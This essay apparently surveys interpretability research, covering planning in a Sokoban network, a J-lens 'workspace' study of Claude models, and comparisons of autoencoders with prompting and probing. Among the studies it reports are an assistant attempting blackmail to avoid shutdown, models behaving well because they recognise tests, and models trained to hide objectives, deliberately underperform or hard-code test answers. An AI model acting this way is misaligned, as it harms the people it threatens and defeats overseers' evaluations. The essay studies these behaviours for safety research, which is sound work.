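Training a probe also produces a vector for each answer, such as "left" or "never". Bush and colleagues added these vectors to the activations at chosen squares to change the network's plan. They made 200 levels with a short path and a long path for the player to reach the boxes. Without interference, the network takes the short path. They added the "never" vector to the squares on the short path at every step. Until the player entered the first square of the long path, they also added the vector for the direction of entry to that square. In another 200 levels, they used the same method to send a box to its target by a longer route.

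They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the whole level the longer way. For comparison, they repeated everything with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
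| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes often succeeded too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path makes the network more likely to take the long one. Results varied widely among the untrained probes but hardly at all among the trained ones. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed to match the longer route. This proves little about the edited squares, because they used the same kind of probe to change the plan and to read it. But they had marked only the beginning of the long path, so the network must have filled in the rest.

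The researchers succeeded less often when they left out the "never" marks, especially with the player's path. The vectors had little effect when they were too weak and disrupted the network when they were too strong.

The same kind of edit can also help the network. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the network could solve without extra time. When they marked the corridor entrance as a square the player would step onto, or the near box as one to push out of the way, the network solved levels it had failed before. In the second layer, marking the entrance worked well, but marking the box worked no better than using an untrained probe. In the third layer, marking the box was much more effective than marking the entrance. A structural description that treats both marks as parts of the plan doesn't explain why marking the entrance works better in the second layer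 and marking the box works better in the third.

### From the plan to the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of another network of this design by hand and found that they could read its plan without a probe. For example, one channel is active at the squares from which a box will move right. They identified 59 such path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. It solved 10.5% fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% fewer when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

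They then edited the channels to make the network choose a different next move. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the channels for boxes, compared with 82.5% for probes. With the channels for the player, it succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. (These rates are for single moves, so they aren't comparable with the rates for whole levels in the table.)

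The weights between path channels are easier to interpret because each channel has a clear meaning. Some weights extend a route by copying an activation from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Weaker weights let the route turn a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the route, weakening it until another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. To test the effect of walls, the researchers made the negative activations near a wall positive in one level, and the planned route then went straight through the wall.

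Taufeeque and colleagues found no comparison of route lengths in the network, though one would expect it because the network lost a little reward with every step in training. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. When the researchers started it with two nearly finished routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the one with 13 steps over the one with 7. Someone who had assumed that the network planned using a penalty for each step might have spent a long time looking for that penalty in order to change it.

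It also gave them some control over how far the network can plan. On boards larger than those in training, the activations fade as a route gets longer, and the plan never reaches the end of the route. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, which raised the maximum size of zigzag levels the network could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25 squares. Larger factors could make the network unreliable. In one case, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

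Of these interventions, this one comes closest to a setting for planning depth. The researchers used it to make plans longer, but a factor below 1 might make them shorter, which would directly test one of Mayer's limits. The test would have to show that the network still solves small levels and that it can't make up for the shorter plans by replanning as it goes, like the server program with its two-step cap.

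### A planner for one kind of puzzle

The Sokoban network seems to have learned a search, not just a collection of reactions. Bush and colleagues found that it still connects boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes, although it was trained only on levels with four. It also does this when they remove the player from the board. When they added a wall across a planned route, it found another route. It was less reliable when they removed a wall, and sometimes kept its old route after a better one had opened up.

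Training also seems to produce this search reliably. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and route-extending weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points, whereas networks trained on modular addition learned different algorithms. But all five Sokoban networks have the same architecture and learned the same game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, though they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

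The network's search is narrower than the general search Wentworth needs. It builds routes on a grid, in four directions, between boxes and targets. Someone could probably make it aim for a different square, as in the maze, but there is no obvious way to give it a goal that isn't a route, such as keeping the boxes as far apart as possible. Both groups changed the network's routes or next moves, but neither gave it a new kind of goal. Nobody has explained some of the network's behavior, either. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say what determines when it switches from one box to another, and moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

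Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The evidence for search is strong, but the evidence for a goal is weaker because it consists mainly of activations that favour routes to targets, which the researchers say differ from an ordinary measure of value. Still, the network confirms part of the worry about hidden planners, because it learned to plan without being given a planner.

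Finding the plan required a structural hypothesis, because a probe has to predict something. Bush and colleagues chose what to probe for by imagining how a planner would use a grid, and Jenner and colleagues guessed where a chess network would keep a future move. But the hypotheses left out details that matter for an intervention. In the Sokoban network, many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so an edit at the obvious position would be in the wrong place. In Leela, the chess network, information about the future move is mainly on the square where the piece lands, not the one it leaves, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. Guessing will also be harder for systems that don't work on a board, because people can't list the possible moves or draw the plan as arrows.

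The researchers needed more detail for some changes than for others. They could send the player along a different path with simple probes, without explaining how the weights produced the plan. To extend the plan on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the weights. Cruder changes, such as multiplying all the weights, didn't work as well.

### How close this comes to a safety constraint

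None of these experiments tested a safety constraint. The "never" marks in Sokoban come closest, because they make the network less likely to plan to enter certain squares. They resemble Holtman's filter on a list of actions, but act inside a network that has no such list.

A filter outside the network could also block any move onto a forbidden square. This would work every time and require no interpretability research. But the plan might still go through that square, and the player could get stuck in front of it. The marks can instead change the plan itself, so that the network looks for another way to finish the level.

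They are less reliable than a filter. Even the best result, 98.8%, means two or three failures in 200 levels, although the network may simply not have finished those levels. The conditions were also easy, because there was always a permitted path and the researchers marked where it began. A safety test would include levels where the forbidden path is the only one or is much shorter than the others, since a planner has the most to gain from ignoring the marks there.

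## Experiments on how reasoning is organised in language models

A language model has no board where its plans could appear as arrows, so researchers need another source of ideas about what to look for. A team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started from a theory of the human brain and tested whether the structure it describes also fits a language model.

### From the brain to the J-space

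According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, movement and language, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. They exchange results through a shared workspace. Only a little information can enter the workspace at a time, but every processor can then use it, and the person can talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The rest of the brain's processing happens automatically. Baars wanted to explain conscious awareness, but researchers can test his claims about how information moves without taking a position on awareness.

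Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with just one supposed feature of a workspace, that a system can put the workspace's contents into words.

For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a vector of activations that every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to this vector h at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's vector at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 short pieces of ordinary text:

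J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)], for t′ ≥ t.

This matrix of derivatives is a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The model already has a matrix that turns its last vector into a score for every token. Combining that matrix with the Jacobian gives one direction for each token. Adding to an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one sentence.

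There are more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so enough of these directions together could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as whatever a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

When the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the tuned lens, often misses such steps because it is trained to predict the final output from earlier layers. On a question that requires the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens shows "red" from early on, while the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why in *External commentary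 on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The tuned lens captures whatever usually follows from a thought, including calculations the model hasn't done yet. The J-lens measures the effect of a change too small to set off those calculations.

### Swapping one concept for another

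To test whether the model uses "spider" to get its answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 5 and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

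Since the J-lens picks directions for their effect on what the model says, the "spider" direction might partly encode "8", and swapping the animals might change the answer directly. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to work out the animal first. Nanda found this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some questions in his replication.

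The researchers also built representations of concepts without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activations over texts about each concept. They split each representation into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer questions that required an unspoken step.

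| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the five likeliest words | Answer changed to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. These results are also less likely to be false positives than those of many intervention tests, because the J-lens is linear and the researchers computed it from general text rather than searching for a map that made the swaps succeed.

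A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap made it give China's answer to all three. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. Even the stronger swap failed in nearly half the cases, so it isn't a reliable way to intervene. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and the results were worst for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or it represents them in directions that don't match the words for them.

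### What the model does without the J-space

According to the theory, routine processing doesn't need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

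A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how long each line is. No numbers appear in the J-space while it does this, and changing any count there from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model is asked how long the line is, numbers do appear there, and the same change turned its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use the same information in two ways, and intervening on the J-space affects only one of them.

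The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. They spared the words that the model was about to say, to avoid just blocking its output. The most extensive version reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with an unspoken step. It hardly affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

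This is close to the kind of limit on reasoning that Mayer wants, and it can be applied without knowing what any particular direction means. But it also removes a lot of useful ability, and the model can partly get around it by writing down intermediate results and reading them back later, much as the server program could get around its two-step cap. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

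It is also hard to predict which tasks will be affected. Translation might seem more routine for a language model than a multiple-choice exam. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *No Space Like J-Space* that the work defines automatic processing only as whatever doesn't need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they can't tell in advance which tasks will need it. So the division between flexible and automatic processing describes their results well, but it does little to help a developer predict what a new intervention will break.

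### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans how a line of verse will end before writing it, even though it produces one token at a time. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

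Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with the J-lens. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model had changed an earlier word to suit the new ending, since "coming light" would have been odd, and a direct push towards the word "light" wouldn't explain that change.

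The chosen rhyme is therefore part of a plan, and researchers can intervene on it. The plan is modest and falls short of the standard that Bush and colleagues set for the Sokoban network. These experiments show that the model has a target and picks words that lead to it, but not that it tries out whole lines and compares them.

In another experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, read that the last choice had made it happy or sad, and then had to choose again. At the end of the instructions, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two versions, both choices flipped. Nanda saw no good alternative to the explanation that the J-space held a decision, because the words appear there well before the model has to write a letter. He was also struck that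 the steps of a calculation appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 first has 21 in the J-space, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49.

### Early, middle and late layers

If layers do different jobs, changing certain layers might limit a model's reasoning without anyone having to decode what those layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of the models they studied into three stretches. In roughly the first third, the J-lens shows mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it shows concepts that persist across words, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next word.

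The early noise might mean only that the J-lens doesn't work in those layers. To check this, the researchers fed the model blends of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured the activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the blend changed. This supports the boundary between the first two stretches of layers, and resembles what the theory calls ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the brain version of the theory, had complained that an early draft lacked such evidence.

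They also describe an experiment that separates the early and late parts of the middle stretch. The model read a passage that clearly implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the late part made the model less likely to say it in both cases. Removing it from the early part hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often. The model apparently needs the concept early on to avoid saying it, so deleting a forbidden concept from the early part could make the model mention it more.

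Cruder experiments remove or rearrange whole layers. In 2024, Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from several language models and swapped neighbouring layers. Most next-word predictions stayed the same unless the change affected the very first layers. The same year, Qi Sun and colleagues reported that models also keep working when several middle layers are skipped or run in a different order, although reordering reduces performance more on mathematical tasks than on others. Replacing the middle layers with repeated copies of a single layer reduced performance more than skipping them.

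These results suggest that middle layers read and write in a common format, as one would expect if they share a workspace. The results are also evidence against a planner occupying one particular layer that someone could switch off. The damage from repeating a layer shows that the middle layers aren't simply copies of each other.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2025) later found that skipping layers in the second half of several open models had much less effect on later computation than skipping earlier ones. On questions with many steps, they found no sign that the models used extra depth to combine the results. This is a reason not to assume that adding layers makes a model reason through more steps, though it doesn't contradict the Mars and spider examples, which have one unspoken step.

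A more selective change targets the connections between positions in the text. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the model's middle layers that most faithfully copy J-space directions from one position to another. They then planted a concept in the model's activations while it read a question, and asked the model whether it noticed any foreign thought. It named the planted concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when those heads were disabled. Disabling them changed the model's next-word prediction at 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. This intervention is fully architecture-level because it cuts a route between parts regardless of what the route carries, but only a detailed analysis of the weights could show which heads to disable.

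### Removing and adding concepts

With the J-lens, researchers can try something like Mayer's idea of leaving out the concept of manipulation. Each direction corresponds to a word, which also avoids part of Byrnes's problem of unlabelled entities.

Gurnee and colleagues removed a different concept, that of a situation being fake. In their fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the removal, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

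Removing a concept can change how a model reasons, in this case for the worse. Recognising that the scenario was artificial had been preventing some of the harmful behaviour. In most runs the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Anyone who removed "leverage" or "threat" to try to make a model safer would have to check for similar unexpected effects.

Such a removal would also be incomplete. The standard J-lens has no direction for "blackmail" because the model reads the word as more than one token, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to derive a direction for a longer word from passages that lead up to it. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German. More fundamentally, the concept survives outside the J-space, as Spanish did. The researchers warn that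 a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space.

They also tried to add concepts through training. If the model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to talk about its reasoning, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does without interruption. They stopped Haiku 4.5 in the middle of various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations relevant to the task. They never trained it on the tasks themselves.

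In one evaluation, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though it was not asked to reflect. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" now appeared in the J-space, and removing 176 such directions raised the score to 0.22. In a second evaluation, which instructed the model to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar removal raised it to 0.23. The added concepts therefore account for nearly all of the improvement in the first evaluation but only part of it in the second.

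### What depended on the theory, and what depended on the tools

The reflection training is the best example of an intervention that came from the structural description. It is based on the idea that speech and silent reasoning share a store. The training doesn't use the J-lens, so any developer who can train a model could try it, but the researchers needed the lens to show why it worked.

The swaps, by contrast, need a direction for each concept, which the theory doesn't supply. The theory also wasn't essential for thinking of them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that others had already used the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the J-lens, to find the unspoken step in a question and change the answer. The theory added a reason to test the same concept in several kinds of task. Without that comparison, someone might have concluded from the changed answers that the swap had replaced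 the model's knowledge of the passage's language everywhere.

The theory fits only in part. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, at the research groups Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities, point out that nobody has found the separate specialised processors that a workspace is supposed to connect. A language model may instead consist of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees, which would make it less clear what sending information to all of them means. The capacity also matches only loosely. About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, but many belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at once across all its layers, and one or two at any single layer. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be present without any indication of which belongs to which.

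Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some shared store and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure, some of which might not hold for other models. He replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. Gurnee and colleagues also found a J-space in a Claude model that had not yet been trained from a text predictor into an assistant, so that training can't be its only source.

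The general description and the recipe therefore carried over from one model to another, but the directions did not, so someone has to compute a new matrix for every layer of every model. This takes little text, since as few as ten short texts gave better results than the older lenses. An instruction like "remove this concept from the workspace" could be written once and carried out in each model with its own matrices, which is roughly what Mayer's approach needs.

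So far, all these models are transformers that learned mainly from text and act by producing it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this is why words work so well as labels for the store. They predict that a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace, and a lens made from a vocabulary could miss any reasoning there.

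## Detailed reverse engineering against simpler methods on the same tasks

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of compute, and researchers have to label its features before they can use them. A developer who wants to change or monitor a model has simpler options, such as prompting it, training it a little more, or averaging some activations. Since 2025 several groups have compared autoencoders with simpler methods on the same tasks. An autoencoder covers only the first step of reverse engineering, finding the features, so the results are better evidence about the field's most popular tool than about the larger goal of explaining whole networks.

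### Starting from a concept

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023. Researchers start with a concept or a kind of behaviour, such as honesty, and look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that accompanies it. They don't need to know which circuit produces the pattern.

In the simplest version, they run a model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that don't, and subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first:

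w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋).

The product h · w then measures how strongly a new activation h expresses the concept. Replacing h with h + αw steers the model towards the concept, and α sets the strength. The maze researchers made their cheese vector in much the same way. Zou and colleagues' own method, linear artificial tomography, pairs up activations, takes the difference within each pair, and uses the direction along which those differences vary most.

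A direction for honesty is a high-level description because it leaves out what individual neurons and weights do. But honesty is something the model has learned, and adding the vector doesn't change which parts the model's reasoning has or how they connect. Representation engineering is therefore top-down, like Mayer's proposal, but it doesn't intervene on the architecture.

### Making a model write about a topic

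*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. For each layer tested, it took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of labels for autoencoder features, so every concept had a matching feature. Methods that need training could use 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

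In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while one of the methods pushed it to mention the concept. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. For example, if the concept is bridges and the instruction asks for a recipe, an answer that only discusses bridges scores zero.

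In the detection test, each method had to pick out texts that contain the concept. To make the test harder, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
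| Finetuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Autoencoder steering averaged 0.165. Because the lowest score above zero is 1, at most about 17% of its answers scored above zero on all three counts, compared with at least 45% for prompting. A classifier that only counts words also beat the autoencoders at detection.

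The results in the table are mixed for representation engineering. Averaging activations worked better than the autoencoders, but Zou and colleagues' tomography steered worse than the autoencoders. Prompting and finetuning were clearly the best at steering, and neither requires looking inside the model.

The autoencoders may have scored low partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labelling tends to describe a feature by particular words and miss more abstract meanings. So they also ignored the labels and picked, for each concept, the feature that best separated the training examples. The detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell to 0.157.

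*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) had more success with better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and compared this with the tags. They then dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose each feature's steering strength separately.

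With these features, steering matched LoRA's AxBench score on several of the sites, though prompting still scored higher. Steering scored almost as well as prompting for including the concept, but lost points mostly because the model wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. They also selected the features that best fitted some tag, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept and has to hope that the autoencoder learned a feature for it. The experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

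### Why a good detector may steer badly

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and nearly the worst at steering. A two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron A holds c + n, where c is the strength of the concept and n is an unrelated signal, and neuron B holds only n. The best detector is A − B, which cancels n, so a probe will learn the direction (1, −1). But when the concept appears in a text, it raises A and leaves B alone, so its effect is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers B, which disturbs whatever the network uses B for. Subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from those on texts with it gives (1, 0), provided that n has the same average in both groups.

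A probe that finds a planner may therefore not provide a way to intervene on it, and the only way to know is to try. Intervening worked for Bush and colleagues, who changed the Sokoban network's routes with vectors from their probes.

### Recognising harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task that they had expected to suit autoencoders. The task was to detect harmful user requests from Gemma's activations. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text, for example to have its words counted. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless uses of harmful text that weren't in the training data.

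They predicted that a classifier restricted to a few autoencoder features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so cope better with the unfamiliar prompts. Instead, it did worse on them than an ordinary linear probe, which could use all the activations and was nearly perfect on both sets. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

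*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* summarises a parallel study with a similar result. Probes built on autoencoder features didn't consistently beat the alternatives, even under difficult conditions chosen because the features might help there. Partly because of such findings, the DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from autoencoders.

The autoencoder did help the team notice a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate the autoencoder's contribution. But Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with less effort, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored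 highest.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the comparison could show about autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough for the task. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one people have in mind. If the model's concept agreed with the researchers' "harmful intent" on 98% of prompts, an autoencoder that found it would score worse than a probe trained on the researchers' labels, even though the model's concept might better predict which requests the model will refuse. On this view, the probe is the right tool for sorting prompts, but the test doesn't show which tool explains the model better.

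### Finding what someone has hidden

For steering and detection, researchers know in advance which concept they want, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the objective.

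The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to rank the tools. Marks later said that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good alternative to autoencoders in this game. He took this as evidence that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than he had thought. But in another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, prompting alone was not enough for the investigators to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

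Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

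With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool makes the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, using a wide range of texts written by a second language model. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three involves reading activations.

Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Steering towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

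The comparison isn't quite even, because a second model wrote prompts for the three winning tools. Without it, they did no better than chat. The autoencoder and two other tools for reading activations used 50 fixed, general prompts, which are less likely to trigger a behaviour that appears only in special situations. Sheshadri and colleagues say support such as prompt-writing matters as much as the underlying method. The difference in support may account for much of the gap.

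An autoencoder helped in one case, where a model had become sceptical of AI regulation but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one run out of 16. With an autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight. But with two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, a model cheated on impossible coding tasks by writing in the expected test answers. The investigator saw autoencoder features for programming-contest problems but still asked generic questions about puzzles, so it missed the cheating.

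### Is full reverse engineering worth its cost?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field has spent more than a decade and millions of dollars for almost no return. They recount a 2023 project in which DeepMind researchers worked for months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The neurons the researchers identified explained less of the model's behaviour when the task's format changed slightly. In another case, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried different sentences.

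Some of their other examples are weaker evidence. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they were poor explanations. But saliency maps were never meant to decode circuits, so their failure is weak evidence against decoding them.

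Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the terabytes of weights in a leading model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to take in, perhaps a paragraph, without leaving out rare cases. The danger often lies in those cases. They recommend the top-down approach of other sciences, such as meteorology, where researchers forecast the weather without tracking molecules. They offer representation engineering as the best example in AI.

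The compression argument is a good reason not to expect one readable summary of a whole model. But it applies at least as strongly to their alternative, since a single vector for honesty leaves out far more than a circuit does. A structural description leaves out even more, but it can still be useful for safety if it supports a constraint that doesn't depend on predicting each case. For example, Holtman's filter blocks any action that someone can recognise as illegal, however unusual the situation.

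Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a less sweeping conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but says this taught it little about what autoencoders are good for. It now picks a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, and recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate.

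The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, this simple method was more effective than complex ones. Later, removing words like "fake" from the J-space had a similar effect in the blackmail scenario.

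Nanda also told Robert Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. He sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team's published position is milder. The team doesn't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering could succeed with more time, and it doesn't ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

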